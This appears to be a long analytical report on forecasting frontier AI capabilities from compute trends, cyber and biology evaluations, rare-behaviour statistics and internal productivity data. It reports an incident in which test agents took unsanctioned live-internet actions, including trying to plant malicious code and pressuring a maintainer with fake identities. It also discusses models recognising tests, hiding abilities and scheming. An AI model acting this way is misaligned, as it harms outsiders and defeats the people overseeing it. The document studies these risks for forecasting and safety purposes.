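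Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between compute and ability. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The scaling law for loss has no term for this training, because the aim is no longer to predict text. Two models trained with the same total compute may also have divided it very differently between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, although larger training runs still help. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because developers began to release reasoning models. In their data, every model that advanced the frontier after that date was a reasoning model.

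Developers and users can also use more compute when a model answers a question. According to Bengio and colleagues, letting models work through intermediate steps has brought particularly large gains in maths, software engineering and science. Producing one token takes roughly 2 × N operations, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ for a model of Chinchilla's size. If such a model writes a million tokens of reasoning instead of a thousand, it uses at least a thousand times as much compute. Its training compute stays the same, so a regulator who knew only that figure could not distinguish the two uses.

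Researchers have begun to account for the compute used to run a model as well as the compute used to train it. Krajewski and colleagues extended their law to include the number of attempts a model gets at a programming problem, which counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. Predictions for held-out results were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points. Extra attempts helped more when the model had more training compute. The formula suits tasks whose answers a program can check, such as code, because otherwise the user doesn't know which attempt to keep. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) instead combines training compute with the amount of relevant text in the prompt. Its fits cover a thousandfold range of compute, but they come from modified versions of Llama 2, a much older family of models.

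### How to use compute trends

For a forecast one to three years ahead, I think an analyst should start from trends in measured performance and use compute mainly to judge what would change them. The ECI and time-horizon trends already include the effects of better methods, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, as far as testers allowed for them. A forecast from training compute alone leaves out these effects, so it will usually be too low.

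In the formula from Ho and colleagues, fivefold yearly growth in training compute raises capability by 0.168 × log(5), or 0.27 units a year, and better methods add 0.30, for a total of 0.57. If compute only doubled each year, the total would be 0.41. Under their conversion to time horizons, the doubling time would then lengthen from about 4 months to about 5.5. If training compute stopped growing, the doubling time would be about 7.6 months and roughly half of the yearly gain would remain, although the estimate for better methods ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units.

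This calculation probably understates the slowdown because it assumes that methods would improve just as fast with less compute. Researchers need compute to find better methods, and Lourie and colleagues (2026) note that experiments, not final training runs, account for most of the cost of developing a model. If a shortage of chips or power limited both experiments and final training runs, progress would slow by more than calculated. If developers only moved compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning or to answering questions, progress might hardly slow.

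Scaling laws for task scores are most useful when they are fitted to models from the same developer, trained on similar data and tested on the benchmark being forecast. Even then, the evidence supports extrapolating over only a roughly tenfold increase in compute, which takes about 17 months at the current rate of growth. Beyond that, analysts should widen the range of their forecasts rather than rely on the curve. They also shouldn't use a steady rise in knowledge test scores to forecast reasoning or cyber skills.

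Governments can improve these forecasts by asking for separate compute figures for pre-training and reinforcement learning, as well as the compute used per answer in each test. A single training total is enough to apply a legal compute threshold, but forecasters need this breakdown. With scores at several levels of spending per answer, an analyst could see whether a new model is better at the same cost or scored higher only because more was spent on each answer. For the minister's question, this means testing each model on the network simulations with budgets of, say, $10, $100 and $1,000 an attempt, and forecasting the scores at each budget separately.

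## Reasoning from red-teaming and dangerous-capability tests

Trends in scores and compute are about general ability, but the minister's question is about one harm. Governments and developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether a system can do something that would enable a particular harm, such as attacking a network. A success is stronger evidence than a failure, which may only reflect a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little computing power.

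In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step attack on a corporate network. The model could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on operational technology (the computers that run industrial equipment). AISI cautioned that it might still be good at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the simulation. By May, a newer version had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Even if the April version was unable to complete it, a policy that relied on that failure would have been out of date by then.

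### Elicitation gaps

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do with better elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, cites the testing organisation Apollo Research, which observed that models often fail without tools or a scaffold and succeed once they have them.

The gap can be large even when testers change only the token budget. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which measured time horizons on 291 cyber tasks with the help of ten security professionals. GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task to 10.5 hours with ten million, a 3.4-fold increase, or 1.76 doublings. Lyptus estimates that horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger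 budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress.

When testers fail to find a dangerous ability in a model, the result is more reassuring if they were likely to find it had the model had it. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability. If the testers' methods would reveal the ability 80% of the time when a model has it, failing to find it lowers that chance to 17%. If they would reveal it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 41%.

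*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that testers match the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but concedes that there is no clear stopping point because further improvement is always possible. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) goes further, arguing that tests cannot establish an upper limit on a system's abilities because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the best possible result.

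This is right as a claim about proof, but it also accepts that, for misuse, testers need to find only what people could get the model to do. If a well-funded team of experts fails to elicit a dangerous capability, that is therefore real evidence about what an amateur could do with the same model and tools. It is weaker evidence about an autonomous system, which might use abilities that no tester found.

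A developer that wants to argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability has to show how it reached that conclusion. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers document the elicitation process and have independent reviewers examine the report and the transcripts of individual runs. It also recommends supervised fine-tuning (further training on worked examples of the task) to check whether prompting alone missed a capability.

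Researchers can test elicitation methods too. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to show a skill only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the skill without it. Because the researchers knew the models had the skill, they could attribute any shortfall to the elicitation method. They warned that their results might still make elicitation look easier than it is, because an artificial lock may be easier to open than whatever hides an ability in an ordinary model.

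### Safety margins

The usual response to elicitation gaps is to treat a test result as a lower bound and leave a margin above it, as *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends. A developer can do this by setting an alert level well below the level of ability that worries it. The margin has to cover both the elicitation gap and any progress before the next test:

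alert level = level of concern / (g × 2^(m/d))

Here g is the factor by which better elicitation could raise the result, m is the number of months until the next test, and d is the doubling time in months. Suppose the level of concern is a horizon of eight hours, tests are run every six months, and g is 3.4, as in the Lyptus study. The alert level is then 84 minutes if the doubling time is eight months, and 58 minutes if it is 4.7 months.

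AISI replaced the first of these doubling times with the second within three months, so a margin can become too small soon after somebody sets it. AISI also finds that recent models gain disproportionately from larger token budgets, so a gap g measured on last year's model will be too low for this year's.

Developers publish little about how they choose their margins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which says the developer may test more often or adjust its alert threshold if rapid progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate. The reviewers gave the framework 25% for its explanation of how it allows for improvements made after training. They asked which improvements and forecasts the buffer was based on, information that outsiders need to check the margin.

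Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. The companies had not shown that the models gave such help.

### What the network attacks show

In April, Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer version had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

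Ten attempts per version are too few to rule out chance. If the two versions were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, the newer version would get at least six of them about 18% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 26% to 88%. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, which strengthens the case for a real improvement. Both versions were called "Mythos Preview", so an analyst tracking the model needs to record which one AISI tested.

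All ten attempts were also on the same network, so the interval doesn't reflect how results might vary across networks. The earlier rewrite of the minister's question specifies 30 networks for this reason.

AISI estimates a trend from a larger suite of separate cyber tasks, each testing a skill such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a web application, because in May it had only two of these simulations. It measures each model's 80% time horizon on the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, has a horizon of 16 minutes.

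In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to 45 minutes at the first rate and 94 minutes at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

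AISI had checked whether the February estimate depended on any one model. When it left out each model in turn, the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is a useful check of how well the past models fit the same trend, but it doesn't allow for a change of pace, and the pace appeared to change with the next two models.

The size of the jump is hard to measure because the suite has too few difficult tasks. Its longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate time horizons. The limit keeps results comparable, but if newer models gain more from extra tokens, it reduces their measured performance the most. In that case, time horizons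 are probably growing faster at the token budgets a serious attacker would use than on AISI's chart.

Other estimates are similar. Lyptus's figure since 2024 is 5.7 months, and AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's software tasks. The three groups use the same method and many of the same models, but their agreement makes it unlikely that a quirk of AISI's tasks produced the rapid growth.

### A network without a planned way in

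AISI's earlier simulations contained weaknesses their designers had planted for the models to find. AISI then spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional research company with strong security controls and no planted attack route. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

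On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) summarises:

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate above 78% on this network. The same three rows also show that a pass-or-fail score can give little warning. Sol scored zero, which gives no trend to extrapolate, and the next model in the table solved the range in every run it completed. Counting completed steps would give earlier warning, but steps are harder to count on a network with no planned route.

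AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guiding the agent could all improve the results. The result is therefore a floor for what the models can do on Zero Energy, but not for what they can do to a real company, because the simulation had no human defenders, cloud services or real users. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, adds that a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though no login details. Weak elicitation makes a model look less dangerous than it is and an easy target makes it look more dangerous, but nobody has measured whether the two errors cancel out.

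The cost is well under the minister's $1,000 limit, and the success rate is well over one half. But the result doesn't settle the minister's question, because it comes from one network instead of 30 and the models started partly inside it.

The NCSC still drew a forecast from the test. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) treats frontier models' progress as changing the risks every organisation faces. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports the NCSC's reasoning that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, so comparable cyber ability will probably reach them during 2027. GPT-6 Astra's release began in September 2026, so adding the lag gives January to March 2027, though the NCSC's wording allows for a longer delay. The date matters because developers can't monitor open-weight models that run on other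 people's computers.

Sceptics fairly object to treating such tests as forecasts of harm. Epoch AI notes their point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. An attacker must also get past the developer's safeguards, gain initial access to the target and avoid detection, and AISI measured none of these. But a quiet period after a launch, like a failed test, doesn't show that a model is harmless, since attackers may have been slow or unskilled. The Jakarta Post reports that by December AI-assisted attacks had targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK ministry, although it doesn't link them to any of the models AISI tested.

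### A null result in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work with potential for misuse. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. Staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

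Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. In the second case, about 172 of every 1,000 novices would succeed with AI, compared with 66 without it.

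The interval is wide because so few people finished. When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed separately estimated 12% and 27%. At the actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, an 80% chance would require roughly 630 participants.

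Less strict measures point to a modest benefit from AI. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 68.8% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the other group. In a pooled analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, AI made success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

These results don't establish a limit on what later models can do. The participants used systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. The models often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose genetic material for one of the tasks, which held them back. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer biology tools make fewer errors of this kind.

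The participants were also weak at elicitation. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Poor elicitation is an error to remove from a cyber test, but it is partly what researchers want to measure in a trial of novices, because real novices would ask poor questions too. Novices' skill at elicitation will change, though, as people get used to AI and developers make it easier to use.

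AISI has published a more worrying result. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. Writing a protocol is only one part of the work. If success at it were independent of success at the other steps, the completion rate would rise by the same factor, which is above the upper end of Hong and colleagues' interval. The completion rate may rise less because people with the practical skill to finish could have found a workable protocol anyway. The studies also differ in their tasks, so their results may not conflict.

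Until someone repeats the trial with newer models, the 2025 result is best read as evidence that models with high scores on biology benchmarks had not yet greatly increased what novices could do in the lab.

### Estimating rare behaviour

To measure a propensity, testers have to estimate how often a system does something, and for harmful behaviour the answer may be very rarely. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs. If its true rate of harmful behaviour were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no cases would be (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 0.3% is the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence. The limit is always about 3 divided by the number of clean runs:

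| Test runs with no harmful event | Highest plausible rate | Harmful events in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Developers can't run enough tests to reach the last row for every behaviour they worry about. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each test query (an input to the model). Instead of recording only whether a query produced the behaviour, they estimate its elicitation probability, the chance that it would do so on any one attempt. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They then proceed as follows:

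1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of each test query, either by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(S) = a × ψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment. This gives the score, and so the probability, of the riskiest query among n.

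The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. For many distributions, the relation in step 3 becomes nearly straight among the most extreme values. An example with invented numbers shows what follows. Suppose that the riskiest of 100 test queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10,000:

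| Number of queries | Chance for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

With each tenfold increase in queries, the logarithm of the probability shrinks toward zero by a third, so the probability rises. A tester who saw no harmful answers in the first 1,000 queries could still forecast that some query among the next million will fairly easily produce one.

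Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on several of the company's models, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results of up to 90,000. For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across a wider range of tests, 72% of forecasts were that close. Underestimates, which give false reassurance, occurred 34% of the time with this method and 72% of the time with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

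The average error was less impressive, at 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses involve tiny probabilities, where even a large ratio makes little practical difference. An analyst should still treat a single forecast as rough.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the total risk across all queries, which can be high even when the risk from each query is low. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

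The method extrapolates from a small number of queries to a larger number of the same kind, all put to the same model. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the queries change, and they note that attackers adapt their requests to the model. The fitted line also doesn't apply to a later model, whose developer may have trained it differently.

### What carries over from a test

In July 2026 AISI stopped a cyber evaluation because agents were acting against real people. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

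The rate differed widely between models, so the overall 8% (10 of 122 runs) doesn't describe any of them. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the other five models took none in 44 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for Mythos 5 would be roughly 10% to 36%. The true uncertainty is larger because some agents found and used accounts and material that earlier agents had left behind.

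These rates can't be applied to ordinary use. At 8%, a million agent runs would produce about 82,000 such cases, while AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. AISI had given the agents open internet access, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended scope to succeed. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also acted this way in some runs where they had what they needed.

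The evidence applies most directly to settings with similar conditions, such as other safety tests and developers' internal research, where capable agents may also work on hard tasks with fewer safeguards than the public version. To learn which condition matters most, testers could change one at a time, for example by forbidding contact with outsiders.

Capability usually increases from one model generation to the next, so analysts can fit trends to it. Propensities are harder to extrapolate to later models because they can rise or fall between versions. Developers train against bad behaviour when they find it and may encourage other behaviour by accident. Mythos 5 and Sol were both frontier models that summer, but their rates differed by a factor of seven.

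Greater ability can also make new kinds of misbehaviour possible. An agent that can't keep up a convincing false identity will score zero for that kind of deception even if it is inclined to deceive, so its score is weak evidence of how its successor will behave. AISI made this kind of mistake with open internet access, which it had judged an acceptable risk with earlier models. It admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Forecasts of propensity therefore need fresh tests of each new model, and past trends are a weak guide at most.

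### When models recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues warn that models now recognise tests more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A model that recognises a capability test might hold back, which would widen the elicitation gap. In a propensity test, it might behave better because it expects scrutiny, or worse because it thinks nothing it does is real. AISI so far has mixed evidence on what the agents in its July runs believed.

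Models' ability to recognise tests can also create a false trend. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 2% of runs when it takes the situation as real and in 0.2% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 1.64%. If its successor has the same two rates but recognises 80% of tests, they will measure 0.56%. The measured rate falls by about two thirds, while the rate users experience stays at 2%.

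Fine-tuning helps detect a model that hides an ability. *Safety case template for frontier AI* argues that a scheming model couldn't resist such training without a sudden jump in capability, but accepts that the training might fail to bring out the ability for other reasons. Fine-tuning is less useful for measuring propensity, because training a model towards a behaviour changes its tendency to behave that way.

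The better check for propensity is to compare test results with records of real use. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among live queries, which would show how close a model is coming to a harmful answer before it gives one. A developer could start with a small release and use its queries to forecast the risk of a larger one, so that the forecast depends less on how the model behaves in a laboratory. The forecast would still miss attackers who wait for the full release, and it would come too late to predict harm during the developer's internal use.

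## From test results to performance in real work

Records of real use can also show how much of a model's measured capability carries over to ordinary work. In autumn 2026, METR's tests suggested that the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a week. OpenAI's records from the same season show that its agents failed at about two thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its researchers gave them. To forecast effects on research, jobs or security, an analyst has to know how large this gap is and whether it is growing.

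### How test tasks differ from work

METR's original paper on time horizons lists five "systematic differences" between its tasks and real ones. Four of them are that in METR's tests, agents work alone, a program scores the result, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. One wrong command on a company's live database can destroy customers' records, while in a test the agent usually just loses some time.

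Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, describes most benchmark tasks as well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. An employee whose manager asks for a faster sales report has to find out which report she means, who relies on it and what they would mind losing from it. A benchmark includes all of this information in the instructions.

Automatic scoring can also pass work that isn't usable. A March note from METR, linked in its *Progress Report* (2026), found that many pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that pass the coding benchmark SWE-bench would not be good enough to merge. Passing shows that the code works in the cases the tests cover, but maintainers also care whether it is readable and fits the rest of the program.

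The way benchmark makers choose tasks may affect how fast scores rise as well as how high they are. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that it mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one to two years. These tasks are likely to be among the next that models learn. Ordinary jobs also contain tasks that nobody chose for this reason, so benchmark results could improve faster than performance at work.

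The gap also depends on the field. METR found that time horizons in maths were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. If horizons double every four months, computer use lags by 21 to 27 months. For making coffee in the real world, METR put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, which METR's note does not explain. Price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs, so a time horizon may have little meaning for those jobs.

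### Tasks that need judgement

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues covers capabilities relevant to AI research and development, where much of the work has no answer that a program can check. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with humans'.

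METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both results can be true only if an evaluation can meet METR's bar without being useful to its staff.

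Ratings like these only rank performance, so an analyst can't use a year's movement from below the bar to just above it to calculate a doubling time or predict when models will design evaluations that METR would use. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and maths because a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a research direction, so progress on such tasks may be slower. Any forecast of automated research therefore depends heavily on whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work.

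METR has also tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a real research project with a precise score. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and in about two years they cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR compared the cost of further progress by people and by AI. It estimated that a person needs roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 of labour, for each 1% gain in speed. Six models then tried to improve an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise.

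METR calls the budget at which people and AI achieve the same improvement the expenditure horizon. Below that budget, AI is cheaper. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the top figure would pay for 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour. The best agents could therefore compete with people on a small but real piece of research, at least where a timed run shows whether an idea works. The human cost is very uncertain because METR based it on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates.

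### Trials with experienced developers

A researcher can avoid the problem of artificial tasks by measuring uplift on people's own work. METR did this in a 2025 randomised trial with experienced open-source developers, and found that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed them down. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, an anonymous online summary, reports that tasks took 19% longer. Time horizons were rising quickly at the time, but an analyst who inferred from them that the tools would speed up these developers would have been wrong.

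In early 2026 METR reported that a follow-up had given the opposite result, with more recent models speeding developers up materially. It also reported that this kind of trial had become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help with the work.

A study can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If she leaves out 40 of the tasks that AI speeds up, the study will show a saving of only about 8% on the remaining 60.

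Many developers also now run several agents at once, which makes time per task a misleading measure of productivity. A developer who finishes three two-hour tasks in the same two hours has tripled her output, but the recorded time for each task is still two hours.

Counting activity instead has its own problems. OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026) says that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but that available computing power had also grown significantly. It describes the amount of code OpenAI's teams produce as easy to measure but hard to interpret. By October, agents were working 11 times as long per researcher as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

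The company's output has not grown elevenfold. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's internal capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI, using a different mix of benchmarks, puts the rise at the frontier since late 2024 at 14 points a year. Much of the extra activity came in the last few months of the period, so it may be too early for it to show up in finished models. Workers' impressions are no better a guide. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, and that METR treated this as very weak evidence.

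### What OpenAI's records measure

OpenAI groups the tasks its researchers give to agents by how long a person would probably need. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded. The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives these rates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
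| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. If the mix of tasks stayed the same, the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months.

OpenAI warns that it may not have. Part of the increase could come from changes in what researchers delegate, and success varies greatly between kinds of work. The update gives some of the rates below, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives others:

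| Kind of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

If 30% of tasks were monitoring and 70% were writing code for the systems that run models, the overall success rate would be 41%. If monitoring grew to 60% of tasks, the rate would rise to 57% without any improvement in the agents. The September report found notable increases between January and August in the use of agents for monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work in the table where agents do best. This finding doesn't show how much the mix of tasks changed within each length band, but it is a good reason not to attribute the whole rise from 23% to 46% to progress in capability. The rise could instead understate progress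 if researchers gave better agents harder tasks of the same length.

The September figures also leave out tasks whose outcome was unclear. If 46 of 100 tasks with a clear outcome succeed and another 30 are unclear, the success rate across all 130 could be anywhere from 35% to 58%. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report needed at least one human intervention. The November update counts work that agents did on their own, so an analyst shouldn't combine the two reports' figures into one series.

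An agent that often fails can still be very useful to someone who can check its work. Suppose a researcher spends 20 minutes describing a three-hour task and checking the result. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time, it saves her 83 minutes of work on average, or 63 after subtracting the 20 she spent. If describing and checking take 80 minutes, she saves almost nothing. Savings like those in the first case may explain why OpenAI's staff value agents so highly despite the failures. Infobae reports that in an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model.

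The same researchers still see people as the main source of ideas. They credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. This is broadly consistent with METR's finding that models lag in judgement, although these researchers are assessing their own contribution.

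### How large is the gap?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam criticizes benchmark projections by comparing them with 80% time horizons he calculates from OpenAI's and Google's internal data. The horizons are about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Projections from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

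Naam's figure of 16 minutes is plausible. METR's success curve, drawn through the middle of OpenAI's two length bands for October, gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The exact match is partly luck, because Naam had more data and raised his figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools.

That adjustment matters much more at an 80% success rate than at 50%. The model discussed earlier had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. If 15% of real requests were impossible regardless of length, the model would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would fall to about 7 minutes, while its 50% horizon would fall only to 6.6 hours. A small share of impossible requests can therefore produce a large gap between tests and real work at 80%, even if the agent works as well as it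 does in tests. Naam says that his conclusions change little with the size of the adjustment.

His comparison also uses a projection rather than a test result. The factor of 33 compares 16 minutes with 8.8 hours, a time horizon converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the success curve has kept its shape, GPT-6 Astra would have an 80% horizon of about four hours. That would make the gap a factor of 15, or just under four doublings.

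Some of the remaining gap may exist because the estimates are based on different people's working times. A specialist might be up to ten times faster than the people METR times. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the project, the same work would be recorded as shorter in OpenAI's data than in METR's. At the extreme, this would reduce the factor of 15 to 1.5. Nobody has timed the same tasks both ways, so the part of the gap that reflects weaker performance could be anything from less than one doubling to five.

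Naam acknowledges that METR and the forecasters he criticises had expected some gap. METR, for example, says Anthropic's internal index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate real improvement. OpenAI accepts that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks. The disagreement that matters for forecasts is over whether the gap is growing. If it stays the same size, METR's chart still shows how fast capability at work is improving, but if it widens, the chart exaggerates the pace.

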